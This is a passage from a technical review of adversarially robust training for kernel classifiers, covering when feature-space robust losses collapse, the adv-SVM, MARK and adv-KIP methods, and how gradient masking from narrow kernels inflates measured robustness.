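The constant b drops out because half the labels are +1 and half are −1. The zero function, f = 0, has a loss of 1, and no other function has a lower loss if ‖v‖ is at most ρ.

If ‖v‖ > ρ, a small enough step f from zero in the direction of v keeps every hinge loss positive, so the loss is exactly 1 + (ρ − ‖v‖)‖f‖, which is below 1. The usual penalty on ‖f‖² is smaller than this decrease when the step is small enough. So f = 0 is optimal exactly when ‖v‖ ≤ ρ, whatever the strength of the penalty.

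The vector v is half the difference between the mean feature vectors of the two classes, so ‖v‖ is half the distance between those means. Training collapses when the radius of the attacker's ball is at least ‖v‖, since the attacker could then move both means to the same point.

For a Gaussian kernel, this half-distance has a ceiling. Similarities are never negative, so the angle between the two means is at most 90 degrees, and neither mean is longer than 1. The means are therefore at most √2 apart, and ‖v‖ is at most 0.707. Collapse is certain once ρ reaches 0.707, which happens when exp(−γr²) falls to 0.75, or

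γr² ≥ ln(4/3) ≈ 0.288

On MNIST with the usual ε = 0.3, r² is 70.6, so training collapses for any γ above about 0.0041. The common default of 0.013 is three times that. With ε = 8/255, γ would have to exceed 0.37 for training to collapse.

These are the most favourable limits, and real classes are closer together. Suppose two images of the same class have an average similarity of 0.4 and two images of different classes 0.25, which seem plausible for a fairly wide kernel. Then ‖v‖² = ¼(0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.25) = 0.075, so ‖v‖ ≈ 0.27. The table shows that, with γ = 0.013, training would already collapse at 16/255.

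Replacing the hinge loss with the logistic loss doesn't help, because the same condition holds for any convex loss that falls as y·f(x) rises. Training one digit against the other nine doesn't help either. The classes are then unequal and the exact condition is slightly different, but a γr² of 0.288 still makes the classifier collapse, so that it labels every image "not this digit".

A collapse of this kind is weak evidence that no robust classifier exists. At an attack budget of 40/255, the feature-space loss forces collapse for every length scale σ up to 5.8, nearly the whole range that Yadav and colleagues searched for their SVMs. Yet their Gaussian logistic regression, with ordinary training, still classified 73.4% of KMNIST images correctly under attack at that budget. Even though 73.4% is an upper estimate, the loss seems a better explanation than the images for a collapse at 40/255.

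### Most of the ball contains no images

The loss is too pessimistic because most points in the ball aren't the feature vector of any image. Every image's feature vector has length 1, so it lies on the surface of a sphere, while the ball extends inside and outside that sphere. A 28 × 28 image also has only 784 pixels that can change, while the ball extends in infinitely many directions.

If a classifier's weight vector is Φ(x) for a single image x, its score for any image is that image's similarity to x. No image can score above 1, but the ball around Φ(x) contains a point that scores 1 + ρ. This contradicts the claim, in an appendix by Xu and colleagues, that the highest score over the permitted images equals the highest score over the ball. The ball's maximum is only an upper bound, which is how Wu and colleagues quote the result.

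How much this matters depends heavily on the training set. In the earlier toy example, with two training points and a test image at (0.4, 0.3), the attacker had to change each pixel by just over 0.15 to alter the prediction. The score was 0.351 and ‖f‖ was 1.315, so the feature vector was 0.267 from the boundary. Setting ρ to 0.267 and solving for the budget gives a feature-space guarantee of 0.135 per pixel, which is 90% of the true distance.

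Now take 60,000 training images and a kernel so narrow that no two of them are noticeably similar. Their feature vectors are then nearly perpendicular. The classifier with the largest margin gives every training image the same weight, +1 or −1 according to its label. It scores each of them correctly at +1 or −1, but ‖f‖ is √60,000, or about 245. The feature vector of each training image is thus only 1/245 = 0.0041 from the boundary, and no other classifier can keep all of them farther away. Solving ρ = 0.0041 for the image budget gives

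γr² ≈ 1/(2 × 60,000) ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻⁶

Suppose a training image is at distance D from the nearest training image of the other class, with γD² = 20. On the straight line between them, the prediction flips about halfway, where the similarities to the two images are equal and γ times the squared distance to each is 5. The guarantee holds only until that quantity reaches 8.3 × 10⁻⁶, so the boundary is √(5 / (8.3 × 10⁻⁶)), or about 775, times as far away as the guarantee reaches.

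Other directions can flip the prediction sooner, because the attacker may be able to approach many images of the other class at once. But after a change of length s, the similarity to the original image is still exp(−γs²). The 30,000 images of the other class are all at least D − s away, so their similarities add up to at most 30,000 × exp(−γ(D − s)²). If b is zero, the similarity to the original image exceeds this sum until s√γ reaches about 1.08. In this example, the true boundary is therefore at least 375 times the guaranteed distance away in every direction.

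The gap arises because no image corresponds to the worst point in the ball. To reach that point, the attacker raises the similarity to each image of the other class and lowers the similarity to each image of the same class, each by 1/60,000. The 60,000 changes add up to 1 and cancel the score. But the similarities within the class were already practically zero, so most of them would become negative, which is impossible for a Gaussian similarity.

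In this example, half the distance between the class means is also 0.0041. Robust training therefore collapses at any larger radius, even though the ordinary classifier would withstand changes to its training images hundreds of times that size. It may not withstand such changes to test images, which may lie much closer to the boundary.

The bound may also be misleading about which kernel to use. For the Laplacian kernel, the radius formula becomes ρ² = 2 − 2exp(−r/σ), which grows much faster than the Gaussian formula for small changes. With σ = 6 and a budget of 8/255 on 28 × 28 images, ρ is 0.52 for the Laplacian kernel and 0.15 for the Gaussian. Unless the Laplacian classifier has a much smaller norm, it appears more fragile under the feature-space loss. Yet in the attacks by Yadav and colleagues on FashionMNIST, the Laplacian SVM was clearly more robust than the Gaussian at that budget,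 though with its own tuned σ.

### adv-SVM

Wu and colleagues turned the feature-space hinge loss into a practical training method called adv-SVM. They minimize

½‖f‖² + (C/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(f(xᵢ) + b) + ρ‖f‖)

where C sets the weight of the losses relative to the penalty. Computing all the similarities between n images takes on the order of n²d operations, so they approximate the kernel with random features, which are cosines of randomly weighted sums of the pixel values. Training starts from f = 0 and repeats these steps:

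1. Draw a training example and a random feature.
2. Compute the current score of the example. The method saves memory by storing only the seeds of the random features and regenerating them when needed.
3. Add a new term to f that raises the score of the correct class.
4. Shrink all the earlier terms by the factor 1 − η(1 + ρC/‖f‖), where η is the step size.

The derivation covers only examples with a hinge loss above zero. The 1 in the brackets comes from the ordinary penalty, and ρC/‖f‖ comes from the attacker. Because of the division by ‖f‖, the attacker's part always pulls f towards zero by the same distance, ηρC, however small f already is. While all the hinge losses are positive, the new terms push f away from zero by ηC‖v‖ on average. The pull is stronger than this push if ρ is larger than ‖v‖, which is the same collapse condition as before.

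Wu and colleagues proved that the method approaches the best solution at a rate of about 1/t after t steps. But the proof assumes that ‖f‖ never drops below ρC. This rules out f = 0, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a run that collapses.

They tested the method on six pairs of classes, two each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MNIST8M, an enlarged version of MNIST. They used a Gaussian kernel with 1,024 random features and made one pass over the data. They used four attacks. The one-step gradient attack and the ten-step PGD attack both had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. C&W searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and ZOO does something similar using only the classifier's outputs. Each cell in the table gives the percent accuracy of an ordinary SVM, then that of the better of the two versions of adv-SVM, which uses a constant step size.

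| Pair | Clean | PGD | C&W | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 99.5 / 99.4 | 97.1 / 98.5 | 93.4 / 96.2 | 91.7 / 97.0 |
| MNIST, 8 and 9 | 99.7 / 99.6 | 98.1 / 98.7 | 83.4 / 89.4 | 91.4 / 93.3 |
| MNIST8M, 0 and 4 | 99.5 / 99.5 | 97.8 / 99.2 | 89.4 / 95.5 | 91.9 / 95.3 |
| MNIST8M, 6 and 8 | 99.7 / 99.5 | 97.5 / 98.8 | 91.6 / 94.8 | 92.1 / 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10, automobile and truck | 75.7 / 75.2 | 63.3 / 66.4 | 47.3 / 51.8 | 52.8 / 54.9 |
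| CIFAR-10, dog and horse | 80.7 / 80.6 | 65.6 / 67.9 | 62.4 / 65.4 | 64.4 / 66.4 |

Robust training helps in every case, at almost no cost in clean accuracy, but the gains are modest. Under PGD they range from 0.7 to 3.1 points. On the digits there was little left to gain, because the ordinary SVM already scored at least 97% at this small budget. On automobiles and trucks, adv-SVM gained 9.6 points against the one-step attack and only 3.1 against PGD. Under C&W it scored 51.8%, barely above the trivial accuracy of 50%, although its clean accuracy was 75.2%. It hadn't collapsed, but it was still close to guessing under attack. (C&W doesn't keep to the budget of 8/255, so this isn't a robust accuracy at that budget.)

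The improvement in speed was clearer. Training and testing against PGD on automobiles and trucks took about 20 minutes. An earlier robust method for linear SVMs took 11 hours and was less accurate under that attack.

The ρ‖f‖ term may not have produced these gains. In the version of the paper that Wu and colleagues published in 2021, the term mistakenly had a minus sign in both the loss and the algorithm, which rewards a large norm instead of penalising it. They later corrected the sign and reported new results, which the table shows. For the two pairs that can be compared, the correction changed adv-SVM's accuracy by at most 1.2 points. On automobiles and trucks under PGD, it went from 65.95% to 66.37%, while the ordinary SVM stayed at 63.32%.

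If the original code contained the same error as the printed formulas, reversing the defence made hardly any difference, and most of the gain must come from something else, such as the step size. This objection doesn't apply if the code was correct.

A very small ρ would explain both why the sign has so little effect and why training doesn't collapse. Wu and colleagues don't clearly state the radius or the kernel width they used in training. Their formula needs an ℓ2 radius, while their PGD attack has an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Putting 8/255 into the formula without multiplying by √d would make r 28 times too small for the digits and 55 times too small for the photographs. With γ = 0.013, ρ for the digits would then be 0.005 instead of 0.14. Training against such a weak attacker is unlikely to collapse, but the guarantee wouldn't cover the attacks in the experiment.

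### A radius that adapts to the noise

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, apply the same idea to regression, where the aim is to predict a number rather than a class. With the square loss, the worst point in the ball gives

(|y − f(x)| + ρ‖f‖)²

They prove that if no permitted change to the input moves the feature vector by more than ρ, this feature-space problem is a relaxation of the input-space one, meaning its worst-case loss is at least as large. That is the same condition as before, and it holds for any kernel.

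However, their table of which input changes a given ρ covers contains an error. For the Gaussian, Laplacian and exponential kernels, it uses 2 − 2K as the distance between two feature vectors, when this is the squared distance. With a Gaussian kernel and γ = 1, a radius of 0.01 covers input changes up to a length of 0.007, but the table lists 0.07. The error doesn't affect the theorem.

To minimize the loss, Ribeiro and colleagues solve a series of kernel ridge regressions, adjusting the weight of each example and the penalty λ after every round. Working through their update gives

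λ = ρ² + ρ × (average error on the training data) / ‖f‖

In this formula, the penalty rises and falls with the average error, so it is larger when the data are noisy. In ordinary kernel ridge regression, the best λ depends on the ratio of the noise to the size of the true function. That ratio is usually unknown, so people have to search for a good λ, but here a fixed ρ is enough. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that with ρ proportional to 1/√n, the error bound shrinks at the same rate as for ridge regression with λ set using the true ratio. On several standard regression data sets, this default did about as well as ridge regression with a cross-validated λ, or better.

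They also ran attacks, but on numerical data sets rather than images. The following results are for Abalone, where the task is to predict the age of shellfish from physical measurements. The scores are R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average, so a score of 0 corresponds to trivial accuracy.

| Training | No attack | ℓ2 attack, 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
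| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature-space, default ρ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature-space, ρ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature-space, ρ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input-space, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Ridge regression does worse than a constant prediction under the ℓ∞ attack, but feature-space training prevents this. Training with the largest radius ρ gives the most robust model against that attack, but the model loses a third of its score on clean data. We would expect this loss as f approaches a collapse, because f shrinks as ρ grows and its predictions vary less with the input.

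Training against attacks on the inputs themselves barely improved on ridge regression, which is surprising because those are the attacks the model would actually face. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-space problem is easier to optimize. That seems plausible, but they tried only one way of training on attacked inputs, with 300 passes over the data. They also tested only regression on a few measurements, where √d is small, and left classification to future work, so the experiments don't show how the method would do on images.

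### What a small radius guarantees

With labels of +1 and −1 and no constant b, the loss of Ribeiro and colleagues has the same collapse condition as the hinge loss, ‖v‖ ≤ ρ. If the labels were random, the terms of v would mostly cancel, and ‖v‖ would be about 1/√n. The default ρ is about that size, so it suppresses patterns no stronger than chance. When the classes really differ, ‖v‖ levels off at a fixed value as n grows while the default ρ keeps shrinking, so with enough data training doesn't collapse.

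But the guarantee is much weaker. For 60,000 images, ρ = 1/√n is 0.0041. With γ = 0.013 on 28 × 28 images, a ball of that radius covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 0.0009, less than a quarter of one step on the 256-level grey scale. To cover 8/255, ρ must be about 35 times as large, at 0.14. Whether training can use that radius without collapsing depends on the distance between the class means.

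## Robust losses that perturb the image

One can also train only against changed images instead of a whole ball in feature space. Wu and colleagues explain that the worst case then has no exact formula because the kernel maps the permitted changes to an irregular set in feature space. Practical methods therefore estimate the worst case, some from the gradient of the score and others from the result of an attack.

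### The exact problem

With two classes labelled +1 and −1, exact robust training looks for the f that minimizes

Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(yᵢ·f(xᵢ + δᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖f‖²

where δᵢ is the change to training image xᵢ and ℓ is a loss such as the hinge or logistic loss. Yadav and colleagues call this a challenging non-convex problem, but the non-convexity is all in the search for δᵢ. For any fixed set of changes, the loss is a convex function of f, and a maximum of convex functions is also convex. If PGD always found the worst δᵢ for every f, the rest would be ordinary convex optimization.

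A second difficulty is that the ordinary representer theorem relies on the loss depending on f only through its values at the n training images. Any part of f that is zero at all of these images increases the norm without reducing the loss, so the best f has no such part. The robust loss depends on f at every permitted version of every training image. These versions are infinitely many points, so the same argument no longer reduces f to a finite sum of similarities.

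The best f still consists of kernel functions, but the optimality conditions centre them on the worst perturbed versions of the training images instead of the originals. We can't find those versions without knowing f, and one image may have many equally bad ones. Yadav and colleagues list a representer theorem for exact robust training as an important open problem.

The exact loss can make a constant classifier optimal. Suppose the kernel is Gaussian, the two classes are the same size, and the loss is convex and falls as yᵢ·f(xᵢ) rises. Suppose also that every training image of one class can be paired with a different image of the other class, so that the attacker is allowed to turn both images in each pair into the same image. Whatever score f gives that shared image, the pair's two losses add up to at least twice the loss at a score of zero, so f = 0 is optimal.

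If no such pairing exists, then by Hall's marriage theorem some group of images in one class outnumbers the images in the other class that share permitted versions with it. A Gaussian kernel can approximate a function that is 1 on the group's permitted versions, 0 on the permitted versions of every image that shares none with the group, and approximately between 0 and 1 elsewhere. A small multiple of this function has a lower loss than f = 0. The exact loss therefore collapses only when the pairing exists, whatever the kernel width.

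Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, two images can be perturbed into the same image if no pixel differs between them by more than 2ε. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, a single pixel that is white in one digit and black in the other makes this impossible. Most pairs of digits from different classes have many such pixels, so the exact loss shouldn't collapse on MNIST, although the feature-space loss does for any γ above about 0.0041. The resulting classifier might still be inaccurate on new digits.

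### Replacing the worst case with a gradient

Yadav and colleagues make the problem manageable by assuming that the score changes linearly within the budget. The derivation has three steps:

1. Use a first-order Taylor expansion. The score at x + δ is roughly f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ, so the loss changes by roughly its own slope, ℓ′, times ∇f(x)·δ.
2. Find the worst δ for this linear function. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker changes every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. Each pixel then contributes ε times the absolute value of its partial derivative, and the total is ε‖∇f(x)‖₁. Under an ℓ2 budget, the total is ε‖∇f(x)‖₂. In general, an ℓp budget leads to the ℓq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 (the dual norm).
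3. Remove the factor |ℓ′|. It depends on f and would make the objective non-convex. For the logistic loss it never exceeds 1, so replacing it with 1 gives an upper bound on the linearised loss.

For an ℓ∞ budget, the result is

Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ·f(xᵢ)) + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ + (λ/2)‖f‖²

This objective is convex and needs no attack during training, but the third step can make the penalty too strong. For an image with yᵢ·f(xᵢ) = 2, the slope of the logistic loss is only 0.12, so the convex penalty is about eight times as strong as the penalty in the linearised loss.

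The approximation works well in the earlier toy example, which had two training points, γ = 1 and a test image at (0.4, 0.3). The score there is 0.351 and ‖∇f‖₁ is about 2.2, so the linear estimate puts the boundary at 0.16 per pixel, close to the true value of just over 0.15. If γ rises to 100, the boundary does not move, but the estimate shrinks to 0.007. The test image now lies on the steep tail of a narrow peak in the score, and a straight line fitted to the tail reaches zero much too soon.

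At the training images, where it applies, the penalty can instead underestimate how much a perturbation changes f. A Gaussian similarity is flat at its peak, so a training image's own term contributes nothing to the gradient there. If all other images are far away compared with the kernel width, ∇f(xᵢ) is nearly zero, and so is the penalty, however large ε is.

The linear approximation keeps an attacked image's similarity to its original at 1, but the true similarity falls. With σ = 2, the value Yadav and colleagues used in their ten-class experiments, changing every pixel of a 28 × 28 image by the full budget lowers this similarity to 0.91 at 8/255, 0.68 at 16/255, 0.42 at 24/255 and 0.09 at 40/255. The drop doesn't change the prediction by itself, but it makes it easier for images of the other class to outweigh the original. The approximation gets worse as the budget grows because the neglected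 part of the Taylor expansion grows roughly with ε² and, under an ℓ∞ budget, with the number of pixels.

Yadav and colleagues say their method uses an upper bound on the robust loss, but the bound holds only for the linearised version. Bounding the true loss would require the largest gradient anywhere within the budget, not just the gradient at the original image.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved a robustness guarantee in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. They divide the gap between the scores of the predicted class and another class by the largest difference between the gradients of those scores within some radius of the image. No change to the image smaller than both the result and the radius can raise the other class's score above the predicted class's.

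For training, they proposed Cross-Lipschitz regularisation, which penalises the squared differences between the class gradients only at the training images. For a kernel classifier built from a fixed set of similarities, this penalty is a convex quadratic function of the weights. They reported that it made kernel classifiers and neural networks more robust without reducing clean accuracy. They calculate the guarantee separately after training, so it remains valid even if the penalty was a poor approximation.

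### Why the gradient penalty avoids collapse

For a Gaussian kernel, the gradient of f can't be longer than √(2γ)‖f‖ at any image. When the budget is small, the feature-space loss in effect uses this maximum as the gradient's length at every training image. The gradient penalty uses the actual length, which may be much smaller. In the earlier example of 60,000 training images with almost no similarity to one another, ‖f‖ was about 245, but the gradients at the training images were nearly zero.

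If the training images are all different, no budget can make a constant classifier optimal under the two-class gradient penalty. With a Gaussian kernel, there is always a function that has the right sign and zero gradient at every training image. A small enough multiple of this function adds nothing to the gradient penalty and reduces the logistic loss by more than it increases the norm penalty, so it achieves a lower total loss than f = 0.

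Even at ε = 0.5, where no classifier can do better than guessing on MNIST, the gradient penalty favours a classifier that separates the training images. The penalty flattens f at each training image but doesn't control how far the flat region extends. A classifier trained this way can have high clean accuracy and still fail under attack, so evidence of its robustness has to come from testing or a separate proof.

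### Kernel derivatives in the solution

The gradient penalty also solves the problem of the missing representer theorem. The loss now depends on f only through its values and partial derivatives at the n training images. Each partial derivative, like each value, is the inner product of f with a fixed vector in feature space. The usual argument therefore works again, and the best f has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + Σᵢ βᵢ·G(x, xᵢ)

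where G(x, xᵢ) is the derivative of the kernel with respect to its second input, and βᵢ has one entry per pixel. For a Gaussian kernel, G(x, xᵢ) = 2γ(x − xᵢ)K(x, xᵢ). It is zero at xᵢ, positive on one side and negative on the other, so training can use it to change the slope of f at an image without changing the score there.

These extra terms make the classifier much larger. Two FashionMNIST classes have 12,000 training images, so an ordinary kernel classifier trained on them has 12,000 weights, while this one has about 9.4 million.

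The theory also requires the kernel and the loss to be twice differentiable. The Laplacian kernel has a sharp point where two images coincide, and the hinge loss has a kink. The method therefore doesn't cover the Laplacian SVM.

### MARK

Yadav and colleagues call their training method MARK, short for Multiclass Adversarially Robust Kernel machines. In the two-class version, they rewrite ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ as the largest value of ∇f(xᵢ)·δᵢ when each entry of δᵢ must lie between −ε and ε. The algorithm stores a δᵢ for every image and repeats these steps:

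1. Draw 128 training images and compute their scores and gradients.
2. Adjust each αᵢ to reduce the ordinary logistic loss.
3. Subtract a multiple of δᵢ from βᵢ, which reduces the slope of f in the direction δᵢ.
4. Move δᵢ along ∇f(xᵢ) and clip its entries to the range from −ε to ε.

If the gradient stabilizes, each entry of δᵢ moves toward ε or −ε, depending on the gradient's sign. The result is the perturbation a one-step attack would make, or its opposite. The attack used in training is therefore much simpler than the 100-step PGD attack used in testing.

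The two-class problem is convex, but Yadav and colleagues guarantee convergence only for λ > 0. Their printed updates omit the λ term, so the guarantee may not apply to the algorithm as written.

With ten classes, f has ten scores, and each βᵢ becomes a table with one entry for every combination of pixel and class. For 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, the total would be 471 million coefficients. Yadav and colleagues prove that the linearised problem has a solution in which each table is the product of one list of pixel values and one list of class values, which reduces the total to about 48 million.

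MARK lets the tables change freely for one or two passes over the data, then replaces them with approximately the closest tables of the required form. The penalty becomes 2ε times the ℓ1 norm of the steepest class gradient, because the slopes of the cross-entropy loss can add up to 2 in absolute value. The objective is still convex, but the set of allowed tables isn't, so the algorithm may not reach the best solution.

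### Gains and cost

Gaussian logistic regression trained with MARK, a robust training method, scored 82.4% on KMNIST at 20/255. With ordinary training, the same type of classifier still scored 73.4% at the larger perturbation of 40/255, so MARK can have added at most nine points at 20/255, and most of the robustness was present without it.

The gain costs some clean accuracy. On FashionMNIST, the robustly trained logistic regression had the lowest clean accuracy of the 13 classifiers compared.

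Some of the two-class comparisons with robustly trained networks also used unequal perturbation budgets in training. For KMNIST, the kernel classifiers trained with a budget of 20/255, while the paper gives the fully connected networks' budget as 16/255 in one place and 12/255 in another. The larger training budget probably helps the kernel classifier in tests at large budgets.

The computing cost is high. These are the approximate times to train a single classifier on FashionMNIST:

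| Classifier | Two classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5 s | 30 s |
| Logistic regression with MARK | 900 s | 86,000 s |
| Fully connected network, robust training | 300 s | 900 s |
| LeNet, robust training | 120 s | 720 s |

MARK makes training about 180 times slower with two classes and nearly 2,900 times slower with ten. Training a separate two-class classifier for each of the 45 pairs of classes would take about 11 hours, less than half the time of the single ten-class run, and each training problem would be convex. Yadav and colleagues don't report combining robustly trained two-class classifiers into a ten-class one.

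### Training on attacked examples

Robust training for neural networks usually replaces the inner maximum with an attack. It runs PGD on each batch of images and updates the network on the perturbed images. There is little evidence on how well this works for kernels, and most of it is discouraging. In the shellfish regression experiment of Ribeiro and colleagues, training on attacked inputs barely improved on ordinary ridge regression.

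Meyers (2024) found that retraining support vector machines on attacked examples is unlikely to stop an attacker, even when a linear boundary can separate the classes. Retraining didn't reliably prevent confident mistakes, and the computing time grew exponentially. Kernel methods are also badly suited to a growing training set. If each of five rounds adds an attacked copy of every original image, the training set becomes six times as large and the table of pairwise similarities becomes 36 times as large.

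An attack may not find the worst perturbation of an image, so the loss it produces can be lower than the true robust loss. Training can reduce the loss under attack by moving the decision boundary away from the images, which is the aim, or by making the attack fail while the boundary stays close to them.

### Changing the training data instead of the loss

In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) instead used PGD to change the training images themselves, so that ordinary kernel regression would produce a robust classifier. Looking for better training images is a reasonable idea because exact robust training already centres the kernel functions on altered images.

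Their method, adv-KIP, uses the fact that kernel regression has a closed-form solution. The score for a new image x is K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹Y, where X holds the training images and Y their labels. Tsilivis and colleagues could therefore calculate how a small change to any training pixel would affect the classifier's predictions. The method repeats three operations:

1. Draw a batch of other images from the original training data.
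2. Attack them with PGD, using the classifier that the current X and Y define.
3. Adjust the pixels in X, and the labels in Y, to reduce the loss on the attacked batch.

The kernels were neural tangent kernels, which describe how infinitely wide neural networks learn. With a kernel for a three-layer fully connected network and the original MNIST images, the classifier scored 98.46% on clean digits but only 0.07% under PGD at ε = 0.3. With 40,000 optimised images, it scored 97.67% on clean digits and 42.94% under PGD.

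Other kernels gave the following results, in percent. The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and all ten classes were included.

| Kernel | Optimised images | Clean | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, 3 layers | 5,000 | 96.31 | 94.82 | 76.62 |
| MNIST, fully connected, 7 layers | 30,000 | 97.21 | 67.04 | 50.34 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 2 layers | 40,000 | 59.65 | 20.49 | 20.37 |
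| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 3 layers | 40,000 | 60.14 | 36.44 | 36.30 |

The attack was essential to the method. When Tsilivis and colleagues optimised the images for clean accuracy alone, the MNIST classifiers had 0% accuracy under a one-step attack.

But PGD with six to ten steps is a fairly weak test, especially for a method that trains against the same attack. On MNIST, the convolutional kernel already lost 18 points when PGD replaced the one-step attack.

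Neural networks trained on the optimised images failed under stronger attacks. A small convolutional network trained on optimised MNIST images scored 97.17% under 40-step PGD but 0.00% under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. The same type of network with standard robust training scored 95.82% under PGD and 88.77% under AutoAttack.

Tsilivis and colleagues also tried the four attacks separately on a small convolutional network trained on optimised CIFAR-10 images. It scored 66.33% under AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 0.00% under a targeted version of AutoPGD, which pushes each image towards a chosen wrong class, and 0.03% under Square, which uses only the classifier's outputs.

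They then replaced the loss in the attack, and separately tried Zhang and colleagues' loss to perturb the images. Neither change helped, as the CIFAR-10 networks still looked robust under PGD but none averaged more than 3.6% accuracy under AutoAttack.

These results are for networks, and Tsilivis and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack on the kernel classifiers, so we don't know how much of the 42.94% would remain under that attack. They did find that a kernel classifier's gradients shrank as the training images changed, just as the networks' gradients shrank around correctly classified images. The kernel scores are therefore probably far too high.

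### Does every robust loss fail?

The claim that kernel classifiers fail completely regardless of the robust loss used looks false at moderate perturbation budgets. The best evidence against it is MARK's 82.4% accuracy under PGD on KMNIST at 20/255. A new attack would have to fool the classifier on about seven of every eight images it classified correctly under PGD to reduce this to the trivial accuracy of 10%.

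That is possible, since stronger attacks did more damage to the adv-KIP networks. Yadav and colleagues used gradient-based attacks, including the same cross-entropy version of AutoPGD that did not expose the failure of those networks. They also used SPSA, which needs only the classifier's outputs but estimates the gradient of the same loss. MARK doesn't train against PGD, so it has less opportunity to exploit that attack's weaknesses, but it directly rewards small gradients at the training images. A targeted attack or Square would be a valuable extra test.

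The claim is still open at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. Yadav and colleagues trained with budgets of at most 24/255, less than a third of that. The adv-KIP kernels were tested at 0.3, but only with attacks too weak to settle the question.

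## Gradient masking

The adv-KIP networks looked robust under PGD because PGD follows gradients, and theirs were misleading. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) defines gradient masking as any defence that works by making the gradient useless to an attacker, for example because it is too small, is too noisy or points the wrong way. Gradient masking can happen by accident, and a narrow enough kernel can cause it in a kernel classifier.

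Gradient masking makes attacks miss adversarial examples, so it can inflate measured robust accuracy but not lower it. A successful attack produces a specific image that the classifier gets wrong, and computing the classifier's scores on that image confirms the error. Masking therefore can't explain a trivial robust accuracy or Wang's finding that kernel SVMs are not robust.

But masking can contribute indirectly. If masking causes the attack used in training to fail to find adversarial examples, the classifier may look robust until someone tries a stronger attack. Two studies can also disagree about similar classifiers because one used an attack that masking defeats. High scores therefore most need checking, such as the 73.4% that Gaussian logistic regression kept on KMNIST at 40/255.

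### How a narrow kernel hides the boundary

The average squared distance between two random images is twice the sum of the pixels' variances. For MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, that sum is about 52.7, so the average squared distance is about 105 and a typical distance is about 10.2. The table gives the similarity of two images at that distance, with the Laplacian kernel at the same σ for comparison.

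| γ | σ | Gaussian similarity | Laplacian similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | 6.2 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.125 | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 0.71 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Single precision, a common number format in machine learning, cannot represent positive numbers below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. At γ = 1, the Gaussian similarity of two typical digits therefore rounds to exactly zero. Most of the score comes from training images that are much closer to the test image than average.

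Tiny gradients stall an attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the gradient's signs, so a gradient of 10⁻²⁰ doesn't slow it, but it stops moving if the gradient rounds to zero.

The direction of the gradient can be a bigger problem. For example, suppose a classifier has two training "images" of two pixels each, (0.3, 0.2) with weight +1 and (0.7, 0.2) with weight −1. Its boundary is where the first pixel equals 0.5, for any γ. A test image at (0.25, 0.5) is on the positive side, and an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can push it across the boundary.

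At γ = 1, PGD with steps of 0.1 raises both pixels and crosses the boundary on the third step. At γ = 100, the negative training image is so dissimilar that it has almost no effect on the gradient, and the attack moves away from the positive image. This lowers the first pixel, which is the wrong direction. The attack ends at (0, 0.8), still on the positive side.

The score falls from about 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻²⁰ in this run, which looks like progress to the attacker, but the similarity to the negative training image falls by an even larger factor. The test image starts out about 5 × 10⁸ times as similar to the positive training image as to the negative one, and ends up about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as similar.

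### The drop in attack success

Han and Rubinstein measured how kernel width affects gradient attacks on Gaussian SVMs. They used pairs of digits from MNIST and from USPS, a set of digits scanned from US envelopes, as well as spam and ordinary email. Each MNIST classifier learned from about 2,000 images. An attack succeeded if it changed the predicted class within 30 steps. These are some of the success rates on MNIST, in percent:

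| Attack | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.125 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 into 2 | 100 | 100 | 36.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 into 1 | 94.1 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 12.9 |
| 3 into 4 | 100 | 53.4 | 14.8 | 5.3 |
| 4 into 3 | 100 | 82.5 | 11.8 | 1.6 |

Clean accuracy stayed between 98.6% and 99.8%, so a narrower kernel seemed to give protection with little loss of accuracy. Han and Rubinstein describe the drop in attack success as a phase transition. That description best fits attacks on the digit 1, where success fell from 90.1% at γ = 0.1 to 36.3% at γ = 0.125, a change in kernel width from 4.5 to 4.0. The decline was more gradual for the other attacks in the table.

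They also predicted attack success without running the attack. They measured the distance from each support vector to the nearest support vector of the other class, then calculated the share of support vectors for which this distance was at most 2/√γ. For attacks on the digit 1, the share was 68.4% at γ = 0.1, 35.0% at γ = 0.125 and 0.1% at γ = 0.5. The last two figures are close to the actual success rates. The method works less well in other cases, such as attacks on the digit 2 at γ = 0.025, where the share was 100% but only 54.8% of attacks succeeded.

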